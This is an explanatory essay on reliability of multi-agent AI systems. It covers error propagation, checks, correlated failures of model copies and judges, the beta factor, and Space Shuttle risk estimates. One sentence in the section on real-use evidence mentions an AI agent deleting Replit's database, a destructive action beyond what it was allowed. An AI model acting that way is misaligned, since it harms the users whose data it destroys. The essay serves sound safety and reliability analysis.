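A company can't test every possible error in every possible team. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use measurements of individual agents to try to predict how their team will respond to an error. They call their method REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

The researchers give a team of agents the same question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted. An AI judge scores how much each agent's input and output changed. The researchers use many such pairs of runs to estimate how much of a change in an agent's sources reaches its input, and how much of a change in its input reaches its output. They then combine these estimates along the routes that messages take.

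In an invented team of two agents, a researcher repeats 80 per cent of any error in its source. A writer repeats half of any error in the researcher's notes and 30 per cent of any error it reads in the source itself. If only the researcher sees a faulty source, the predicted error in the report is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If both see it, the error reaches the report by two routes, and the prediction is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The full method makes this calculation for four types of error at once, including false facts and irrelevance to the task, and allows one type to turn into another.

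Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models of different sizes in six layouts, using questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship, to measure how well REPA ranked the experimental conditions by how strongly the final answer responded to an error. REPA averaged 0.84, while a regression that predicted the final response directly from the inserted error averaged 0.47.

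REPA's advantage over direct regression was much smaller in predicting the size of the response, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. When Yu and colleagues extended the test to ten subjects, the rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average errors from 0.02 to 0.49. An engineer could therefore use REPA to decide which team design to examine first, but not to estimate an expected loss. Its scores measure how much an answer changes, and Yu and colleagues state that the scores are not probabilities of failure.

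The scores also depend on the AI judge. In a separate check, the judge agreed well with two stronger models about changes in factual errors (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well about hallucinations (0.60). Yu and colleagues caution that this check doesn't validate the earlier measurements behind their main predictions.

Like other common-cause failures, a shared error can be much worse than an error in one place. In the experiments, when every agent that read the shared input saw the same error, the average accuracy of final answers over the six layouts fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent saw it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent in a mesh when all its agents saw the error, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in a layout with feedback between agents.

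The small loss from a single exposed agent is compatible with Xie and colleagues' finding that one error can reach a whole team. An agent can repeat a false statement that doesn't affect the final answer, and Xie and colleagues chose a statement that the later work was likely to use. An analyst needs to know both the chance that an error spreads and the chance that its spread changes the result.

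REPA can also help to find the agent that caused a fault. Because an agent late in the chain may have inherited a change from earlier agents, Yu and colleagues subtract the part of each agent's deterioration that upstream agents explain. When they disabled one agent on purpose, this method identified it 77 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for simply choosing the agent whose output had changed most. It also cut false alarms from 23 to 5 per cent. In a related experiment, disabling agents' functions reduced accuracy to about 17 per cent. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent that REPA selected raised accuracy to about 31 per cent, close to the 32 per cent of an intact team.

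### Checks, handoffs and layout

A team can check its work after every step or only at the end. Suppose each of ten steps fails 5 per cent of the time, and a check catches 80 per cent of faulty work and never rejects sound work. When a check finds a fault, the team repeats all the work that check covered.

| | Check after every step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Steps performed, on average | 10.4 | 14.7 |
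| Checks performed, on average | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Finished jobs with an undetected fault | 9.9% | 11.8% |

Compared with a single check at the end, frequent checks reduce repeated work but require more checking. They take less effort overall if a check takes less than about half as much effort as a step. The two approaches leave similar numbers of undetected faults because both depend on the same imperfect check. Improving the check matters more than how often it is run. If it caught 95 per cent of faulty work, undetected faults would fall to about 2.6 per cent with frequent checks and 3.2 per cent with a single check. These figures also assume that a repeated check has a fresh chance of catching a fault, which is doubtful when the checker shares the weaknesses of the agent it checks.

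Kim and colleagues' results suggest which mistakes a coordinator is likely to catch:

| Type of error | Single-agent baseline | Independent agents | With a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out facts established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| Failures of coordination | – | 0% | 1.8% |

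A coordinator reduced omissions the most and arithmetic errors the least. A company that uses agents for accounts might do better to recalculate the figures with ordinary software than to add another language model. More communication can also cause new errors. In the hybrid layout, coordination failures rose to 12.4 per cent and numerical errors to 26.4 per cent, above the single-agent baseline.

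A structured handoff replaces a free-form message with a record that lists each claim separately, with its source and whether anyone has confirmed it. Without such a record, the next agent can't easily tell a verified figure from a guess. Xie and colleagues built a checking program that works this way, splitting each message into claims and comparing them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that the record supports and sends contradictions back for correction. Depending on the setting, it either looks up the remaining claims or passes them on with a warning.

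They tested the program on three frameworks with deliberately inserted false claims, many of them worded to sound authoritative:

| Method | Usable results free of the false claim | Average tokens per such result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Claim checks, fast setting | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Claim checks, balanced setting | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
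| Claim checks, strict setting | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

The fast setting gives most of the benefit. If failed runs use about as many tokens as successful ones, moving from the fast to the strict setting takes roughly 700,000 extra tokens for each additional good result. That may be worthwhile for a payment instruction but not for a restaurant recommendation, so a company needs to estimate the severity of an error to choose a setting.

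The experiment also shows that detecting errors is not enough. When Xie and colleagues let the program detect false claims but not block them, only 3.1 per cent of final results were free of the false claim, barely more than the 2.2 per cent without the program. When the program could block but judged whole messages instead of separate claims, the figure was 40 per cent. The program looked up facts in a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so its success in a company would depend on an equally good source of local facts.

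Checks should also come early. In one framework, Xie and colleagues counted 1.0 round of contaminated work before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 rounds before a correction at step 6. They call this growing resistance to correction "consensus inertia". However, the count measures the work someone would have to redo, not whether the agents had become harder to persuade. It would rise with delay in almost any team.

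A team's layout can help decide where to place a limited number of checks. In a star, the central agent is the obvious place, because in the tests an error there reached every agent, while an error at the edge usually did not. In a chain, an early check protects the most later work. In a mesh, no single agent controls what the others read, so checking the shared conversation may be more effective than checking any one member. Importance measures capture the same considerations for mechanical parts, and REPA offers a rough way to calculate them for agents.

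The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, argues in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that combining safe agents does not necessarily produce a safe team. The report covers teams whose agents all belong to one organisation, and treats cascading errors as one of six failure modes, alongside others such as poor communication, conformity, and conflicting goals. It recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and increasing the possible harm only as evidence accumulates. Staged testing suits teams of agents because simulations can reveal how errors spread before any customer is exposed to them, but only real use can show which errors occur often.

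### Scarce evidence from real use

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, evidence about multi-agent systems in deployment is scarce. The four experiments do not fill this gap, because all of them used test questions or artificial tasks, mostly with teams of three to five agents, and two relied on errors that researchers had inserted. They show what can happen after an error occurs, but not how many errors occur per thousand tasks in a bank or a hospital, or how much damage those errors do. Replit's deleted database was a real loss, but it involved only one agent, so it gives no information about errors passing between agents.

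Companies could collect some of the missing evidence from their own records. Xie and colleagues' program can also trace a false claim in old message logs back to the agent that introduced it. Suppose a company examines 1,000 handoffs and finds 50 with faulty work, of which the receiving agent repaired 30. The company would estimate a repair rate of 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 per cent. If agents also spoil 5 per cent of sound work, that interval implies that a long chain would deliver sound work between 90 and 94 per cent of the time.

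A sample of that size is enough to compare two layouts roughly or to see whether a new checking stage helps. Like the airline tests, it would be too small to measure rare, severe errors.

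## Copies of one AI model that fail together

To catch an AI agent's mistakes, a company can give the same job to a second agent and compare the results. If each agent misses one error in ten and their mistakes are independent, both miss only one in a hundred. But two agents that run on the same model or learned from similar data can make the same mistake, even without communicating. Multiplying their failure probabilities then understates the risk, as it does for three safety valves that one fire can disable.

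### One problem, 27 programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. All 27 versions passed 200 trial cases and then ran on a million more.

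Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 of the million tests. If versions with those failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, ten times as many. The gap was far larger for groups of three or more, which failed together on 704 tests when the expected number was about 0.5.

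Knight and Leveson suggest that the versions failed together because some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. In one calculation, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one point, the other two may lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. All the common faults in a preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so a single teacher's bad habits can't explain them.

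Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had tested one small program and originally concluded only that voting might help less than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many programs drew a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

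Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and without it the average was only about 173. Voting easily corrects for one bad program, but not for a mistake that two of the three programs share. Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, also found dependent failures in code that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems, and mixing different models only partly helped.

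### The beta factor

Engineers who study common-cause failures look for both a root cause, which explains why a part failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several parts failed (Rausand, *Common Cause Failures*). Typical coupling factors are shared design, software, procedures and location. Copies of an AI model have an obvious coupling factor because they share all their weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

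The simplest way to put such failures into a calculation is the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from causes it has in common with the others. If two components each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared causes, which disable both components at once. The second covers coincidences between independent failures.

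Suppose two backup pumps each fail to start 1 time in 100. For a first rough analysis, the IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) gives 0.1 as an example of a "presumably conservative" beta factor. The chance of losing both pumps is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 would have given 1 in 10,000. The true figure is about eleven times higher, even though nine out of ten failures of each pump are independent.

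The formula also changes which improvement looks best. A third identical pump would only reduce the chance of losing every pump to 1 in 1,000, because a shared cause would disable it too. Halving β, perhaps by buying the second pump from a different manufacturer, would reduce the chance to about 1 in 1,700.

The beta factor assumes that every shared cause disables all the components, which is often too simple. Ma reports in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for US nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed models. These can represent a cause that disables only two of four pumps, for example, and analysts estimate the models' parameters from a national database of common-cause failures. Without such a database for AI agents, researchers have to measure shared failures by experiment.

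### Two copies of a small model

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 simulated missions in which one agent handed its work to a second. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary software checked whether each agent had followed the rules, so no AI judge could introduce errors.

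The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B, an open model from the company Mistral. The second agent used the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller Mistral model in another 6,000, and a Google model in the rest.

| Model of the second agent | Mistral Small 24B (same model) | Ministral 8B (same company) | Gemma 3 12B (different company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent failed | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
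| Second agent failed | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both failed | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Both would have failed if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Overlap | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

The overlap is the number of missions in which both agents failed, divided by the number in which at least one failed. With two copies of one model, it was 2,177 out of 2,418, or 90.0 per cent.

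Overlap is a poor way to compare the columns, because it depends on how often each agent fails. Because Ministral failed much more often than its partner, many of its failures could not have coincided with one of the partner's. Even if it had failed every mission that its partner failed, their overlap would have been only 77 per cent.

The odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. For two copies, those odds were about 11.5 to 1 and 1 to 69. The ratio in the table includes a small correction for rare outcomes. By this measure, either replacement greatly weakened the association. The difference between 131 and 107 is small enough to be due to chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that changing the company as well as the model would weaken the association further, but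 they reported that the evidence did not support this. They tried only one replacement of each kind, so the result doesn't show that the company never matters.

The most useful figure for choosing a backup is how often the second agent succeeded when the first had failed. A copy did so 8 per cent of the time and Gemma 13 per cent. Ministral, a different but weaker model, did so only 3 per cent of the time, which made it a worse backup than a copy.

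The overlap could have causes other than the shared model. In a handoff, the second agent may inherit the first one's error. But in another part of the experiment, agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output, and pairs of Mistral Small agents still had an overlap of 83 to 85 per cent. Task difficulty is a more serious alternative, since a hard mission can make any two agents fail. That may be why agents on different models also failed together more often than independent agents would have, 1.9 times as often with Ministral and 2.4 times with Gemma. The 90 per cent figure therefore reflects both the shared model and the shared tasks, and the differences between the columns are better evidence of the model's effect.

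The models were also much weaker than the best models of 2026, and a pair with lower failure rates can give very different results. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used the stronger Grok 4.5 as the first agent and kept Mistral Small as the second, Grok failed 1.7 per cent of missions and Mistral Small failed 5.9 per cent. Their failures overlapped by only 29 per cent, even though Mistral Small failed all 33 missions that Grok failed. An engineer shouldn't apply these percentages to another system without measuring that system's own failures.

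### When one success is enough, and when both must succeed

Suppose two agents each fail 10 per cent of the time and have an overlap of 90 per cent. With J for the overlap, the chance that both fail is

2pJ/(1 + J) = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.095

The other outcomes follow from this:

| | If failures are independent | If the overlap is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 1% | 9.5% |
| Exactly one fails | 18% | 1.1% |
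| Both succeed | 81% | 89.5% |

If both agents check payments for fraud, only one needs to catch a fraudulent payment to stop it. Suppose a fraudulent payment costs $10,000 when both miss it. The expected loss per fraudulent payment is about $950, not the $100 given by multiplying the agents' failure probabilities. With one agent, the expected loss would be $1,000, so adding the second reduces it by only about 5 per cent, rather than 90.

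If one agent books a flight and the other a hotel, a trip succeeds only if both agents do. Assuming independence is now too pessimistic, because it gives a success rate of 81 per cent when the true rate is 89.5. Each agent makes as many mistakes as before, but their mistakes mostly fall on the same trips, so they spoil fewer of them. For the same reason, a chain of ten agents may have a higher success rate than the product of the agents' individual rates.

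A majority vote of three agents needs two successes. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider agents that each fail 39 per cent of the time, like their Mistral Small agents. If the agents were independent, the vote would fail about 34 per cent of the time. With the association they measured, it would fail about 37 per cent of the time, so voting would remove about 2 percentage points of failure instead of 5. (The 37 per cent is an illustration, because the measurements for pairs don't fully determine how often three agents fail together.)

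Shared causes of failure can matter even when no agent is a backup for another. If a bank runs 1,000 copies of a model for 1,000 customers, a shared weakness makes it more likely that hundreds of mistakes happen on the same day, even though the average number of mistakes doesn't change. If each mistake costs the same amount, the expected loss also stays the same, but the loss on the worst day is much larger.

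### Bounds without independence

An engineer who doesn't know how failures are related can still calculate the best and worst cases. For m agents with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the chance that all succeed is at least

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)

or zero if that is negative, and at most the success probability of the least reliable agent. Two agents that each succeed 90 per cent of the time must both succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of cases, which is precise enough for many decisions. But for four agents that each succeed 75 per cent of the time, the range runs from 0 to 75 per cent. The worst case is zero because each agent could fail on a different quarter of the jobs, so that every job has one failure.

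Measuring which agents succeed together narrows the range. Take three agents that each succeed on 60 per cent of jobs. On that information alone, all three could succeed together on anything from 0 to 60 per cent. Now suppose that tests show every pair succeeding together on 46.5 per cent. Agent A's successes cover 60 per cent of jobs. B succeeds on 46.5 of those 60 points, and so does C. Those two parts can't fit into 60 points without overlapping by at least

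46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33

so all three agents must succeed together on 33 to 46.5 per cent of jobs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this idea to four copies of Mistral Small on 717 missions. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 patterns. A computer searched for the probabilities of these patterns that fitted the measurements, within their margins of error, and gave the lowest chance of all four succeeding. Using success rates for single agents and pairs gave a minimum of 24.55 per cent, and adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 41.16 per cent. An engineer could certify either figure as a minimum with 95 per cent confidence, without assuming anything about how failures are related.

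All four agents succeeded in 53.3 per cent of the missions. Because they had all worked on the same missions, counting those successes would have given a higher minimum, of about 50 per cent. The search is therefore most useful when a company has tested parts of a team together but has not yet run the whole team.

Fitting a standard statistical model of correlation to the pairs can be dangerous, although it looks like an easier solution. Bhardwaj and colleagues built an artificial case in which the measurements for single agents and pairs fitted such a model perfectly, but all three agents succeeded together less often than the model implied. The model's minimum should have been correct about 95 per cent of the time, but it was correct 36 per cent of the time with 250 missions and 1 per cent with 2,000. It did worse with more data because the margin of error narrowed around the wrong value.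 They chose this case to be difficult, so it doesn't show how the method usually performs.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. The testing needed is impractical even for ordinary office work. If two agents each fail once in 1,000 jobs, independence implies one joint failure in a million jobs. Confirming with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than this would take about three million jobs without a joint failure.

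### Shared errors across larger models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared errors in many more models by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Unlike overlap, this measure counts only questions that both models got wrong. Agreement on wrong answers matters for voting because two models that choose the same wrong answer can outvote a third that is right.

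More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Being from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points in one set and 7 in the other, after allowing for accuracy and other differences. The Mistral experiment could easily have missed an effect that small, because it used only one replacement model of each kind.

Correlations between pairs of models may not show how often a large group will fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times the 2.1 per cent that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. No method of choosing among the 67 answers could have scored above 94.8 per cent. With so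 few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong, just as the faulty airline tasks made agents that followed the policy appear wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, but some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Part of the correlation also comes from unpredictable events rather than a shared weakness. Even two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 70 per cent chance will make the same error whether or not it happens.

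Shared errors also reduce the value of adding more AI judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, a common formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.44. A thousand judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent ones. If each judge misses 10 per cent of faults, the same correlation corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.46, and two judges would both miss about 5 per cent of faults, compared with 1 per cent if they were independent.

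### Choosing a second opinion

Combining different models doesn't guarantee better results than using the best one alone. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, asked three models to read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 87, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 90. A majority vote of the three failed once. Voting would have helped a user who might otherwise have picked the Qwen model, but it was no better than GPT-5-mini alone. Nine chemicals are too few to rank the models, but Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best one on tasks with checkable answers.

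Tunctürk and colleagues calculated how the vote's failure rate depends on the share of the best model's failures that come from a common cause. Raising that share from 0 to 100 per cent increased the upper estimate of the failure rate only from 6.1 to 7.1 per cent, because the best model rarely failed at all. Failures in the program that combines the answers had a larger effect. If that program failed 5 per cent of the time, the upper estimate for the vote of three rose to almost 11 per cent, and adding more agents could not bring the failure rate below 5 per cent.

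*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that even a varied group of agents can fail together when all of them rely on the same faulty evidence, such as a corrupted search index. If an invoice contains a false account number, three models from three companies can all read it correctly and approve the wrong payment. Checking the number against the supplier's earlier invoices would catch the error, even if one of the same models did the checking.

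## The Space Shuttle's risk over 30 years

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find and fix faults after it enters service. The Space Shuttle shows how hard this is to measure when the most important failures are rare. NASA flew it 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two flights ended with the deaths of all seven people on board. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003.

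### The standard growth model

In 1964 J. T. Duane published a pattern he had found in the failures of aircraft equipment. As total running time increased, so did the average time between failures, and on logarithmic scales the two made a straight line. The same pattern gives a formula for N, the number of failures after t hours:

N(t) = a × t^b

The constant a sets the scale. If b is 1, failures occur at a steady rate, and if b is below 1, they become less frequent.

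With a = 2 and b = 0.5, there are 20 failures by hour 100, an average of 0.2 an hour. The current rate is the slope of the curve at that moment:

a × b × t^(b − 1) = 2 × 0.5 × 100^(−0.5) = 0.1 an hour

The current rate is half the average because the average still includes the early failures. The next 20 failures would take another 300 hours.

Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later turned Duane's pattern into a statistical model. The Crow-AMSAA model treats failures as random events whose expected number follows the formula, so engineers can calculate margins of error.

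Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, cite a handbook rule that the slope of Duane's line, which equals 1 − b, is nearly always between 0.3 and 0.6. Halving the failure rate takes ten times as much running time at a slope of 0.3 and about three times as much at 0.6.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, counted about 16 serious failures of the Shuttle's main engines in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half and three in the second (*Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*). Those counts give a b of about 0.3, so by the end of that period the failure rate was about 30 per cent of the average. The formula predicts three or four more serious failures in the next 250,000 seconds. However, a curve with two constants will always fit two counts,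 so the fit is no evidence that the engines followed the model.

### NASA's recalculation

Crew losses were too rare for this approach, so NASA used a probabilistic risk assessment instead. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) adjusted the latest Shuttle risk model, which included the lessons of both accidents, to match the design at key earlier flights. This estimated, in hindsight, the risk each crew had faced.

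The chance of losing the crew was about 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 90 by the 133rd, according to Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, which cites the paper's figures. Benjamin and colleagues give the size of the main changes in between:

| Change | Effect on the chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|
| Redesign after Challenger | Down about 40% |
| New process for applying foam to the fuel tank, late 1990s | Up about 80% |
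| Improvements after Columbia | Down about 35% |

The risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It was about 1 in 10 by the time of Challenger, slightly higher than at the start, partly because NASA had disabled the ejection seats provided for the early two-person crews. A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), lists disabling the seats among the changes that increased risk, along with an engine upgrade that had unintended effects.

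Risk also rose unintentionally after NASA had to stop using Freon to apply insulating foam to the external fuel tank, because more debris then hit the spacecraft during launch. A piece of foam later fatally damaged Columbia's wing, but the rise in average risk does not prove that the new process caused that accident.

A smooth growth curve would not have shown these steps. Everett and Dezfuli fitted a slope of 0.41 to the Shuttle's flight record. With that slope, a curve that starts at a risk of 1 in 12 reaches 1 in 89 on the 133rd flight, almost exactly NASA's figure. But it gives 1 in 45 for the 25th flight, in January 1986, when NASA's estimate is about 1 in 10. A manager who trusted the curve then would have understated the risk by a factor of more than four.

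The steps come partly from Hamlin's method, which recalculated the risk only at flights that followed important events or redesigns. Gradual improvements between those flights would also appear as jumps. The conclusion that risk barely changed before Challenger is better supported, because the booster seals that failed on Challenger had the same weakness on the earlier flights.

Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, summarises a *Florida Today* story from that February, which cited an internal NASA study that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, noted that NASA had not yet released the full study. Hamlin's paper followed in September and gave a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight, so the 1 in 9 figure probably came from an earlier version of the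 calculation.

### Estimates made at the time

Benjamin and colleagues, Feynman, and the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* report these earlier estimates:

| When | Who made the estimate | Chance of a loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | A consultancy, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | A second consultancy, using more failure data | About 1 in 35 |
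| Before Challenger | NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Before Challenger | Working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| Just after Challenger | A contractor, for NASA | 1 in 78 |
| 1995 | NASA, limited risk assessment | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | NASA, limited risk assessment | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | NASA, full risk assessments | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Every estimate before 2003 was lower than the hindsight figure for the same period, and the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of 10,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A NASA director later told the Los Angeles Times that the agency's estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000, which would still be too low by a factor of 1,000. Each Shuttle had two solid-fuel rockets. About 1 in 25 of all previous solid-fuel rockets had failed,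 and Feynman thought that even with special care, a failure rate as low as 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable.

Feynman mainly criticized how NASA used its own flight record. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and on some flights hot gas had eroded them. Because those flights had landed safely, officials took them as evidence that erosion was acceptable. On one earlier flight the gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Engineers had not designed the beam to crack or the rings to erode, so in both cases the damage meant the design had failed.

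Before Challenger, sealing problems in the boosters were a better warning of the Shuttle's risk than the number of lost crews, which was still zero. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists these problems on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, including each of the last ten. The 24 safe flights were weak evidence of safety, because even if the risk of losing the crew had been 1 in 10 on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been about 8 per cent.

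The estimated risk more than doubled between 1998 and the assessments after Columbia, but much of the increase came from counting more scenarios, so an analyst should check what each figure covers before reading a trend into them. The 1995 study covered launch, re-entry and landing but not the time in orbit, and the 1998 study was similar. *Debris is Shuttle's Biggest Threat*, a news report, describes a later NASA study that found space debris to be the greatest danger. In the 2009 assessment by Hamlin and colleagues, strikes by debris and tiny meteoroids in orbit made up 31 per cent of the total risk.

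Estimates of the Shuttle's risk could rise because engineers learned more, even as better equipment lowered them. After Columbia, tests showed that the wing's leading edge was easier to damage than engineers had assumed. This would have roughly doubled the estimated risk from debris in orbit, but inspections in orbit, repair kits and plans to rescue a stranded crew offset the increase. The risk from debris during launch fell by about 70 per cent, with half the reduction coming from these measures and half from reducing the loss of foam.

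### Known and underappreciated risks

Benjamin and colleagues ask how much of the early risk a good analyst could have calculated before the accidents. They distinguish unknown risks, which nobody has thought of, from underappreciated risks, which people know about but underestimate. Both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks. Engineers knew that the rings could fail in cold weather and that foam could damage the spacecraft, but years of safe flights and poorly tested damage models had made them overconfident.

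To estimate the gap, the researchers took the hindsight model of the first flight and replaced its figures for booster failure and launch debris with the much lower ones from the end of the programme, as if neither accident had happened. This reduced the total risk from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. They repeated the calculation for later flights. Just before Challenger, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found, and before the 87th flight, in 1997, it was about three times.

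These ratios depend on what an analyst would have believed. The low figures apply to boosters that NASA had redesigned and a spacecraft that crews could inspect in orbit. An analyst in 1985 who took the eroded rings seriously could have assigned a higher probability, which would have made the ratio smaller. The 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 is close to the 1 in 42, which suggests the researchers' idea of "known risk" is realistic.

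Benjamin and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere, including in nuclear reactors, where core melts were at first far more frequent than predicted. For rockets without early risk assessments, they estimated the initial failure rate from the number of launches it took to produce ten failures. The American Atlas rocket had ten failures in its first 19 launches, an initial failure rate of 53 per cent. Its early risk was about three times the known part of that risk. The ratio was about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure. They found almost no gap for Delta, which replaced the least reliable parts of an older rocket. The trend lines they fitted to the early flights of these rockets and the Shuttle show risk halving about every 40 flights, though the Shuttle's risk actually fell in steps.

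In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding attribute much of the optimism in Shuttle studies to leaving out human causes. They reviewed more than 50 failures, mostly of rockets and spacecraft, and found that the underlying causes were mainly human, such as inadequate testing, and seldom a part that simply broke. Their method, which scores a programme on such causes, gave a failure probability of 4.5 per cent for a version of the Titan IV rocket, compared with an actual rate of 6.7 per cent. The estimate was fairly close, but this was a single test, and several of the scores behind the total were badly wrong.

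### A margin for missing risk

Engineers routinely add a reserve to estimates of cost and weight, and Benjamin and colleagues want them to do the same for the probability of an accident. An organisation's threshold is the highest risk from all causes that it will accept when a system first enters service. It sets aside part of that threshold, called the safety margin, for unknown and underappreciated risks, and the risks it has calculated must fit within the rest.

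Suppose an agency will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew on the first flight of a new spacecraft, and expects the actual risk to be five times the known risk. The known risk can then be at most 1 in 500, leaving a margin of 4 in 500 for unknown risk. A design with a calculated risk of 1 in 200 appears twice as safe as required, but its likely risk is five times higher, or 1 in 40, so the agency should reject it.

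Their guidelines for choosing the margin, in simplified form, are:

| Type of system | Margin, as a multiple of the known risk | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses, and the risk has stopped falling | 0 | Several rockets after 125 flights |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | About 1 | Delta |
| Moderate time pressure, cost as important as safety | About 2 | Atlas |
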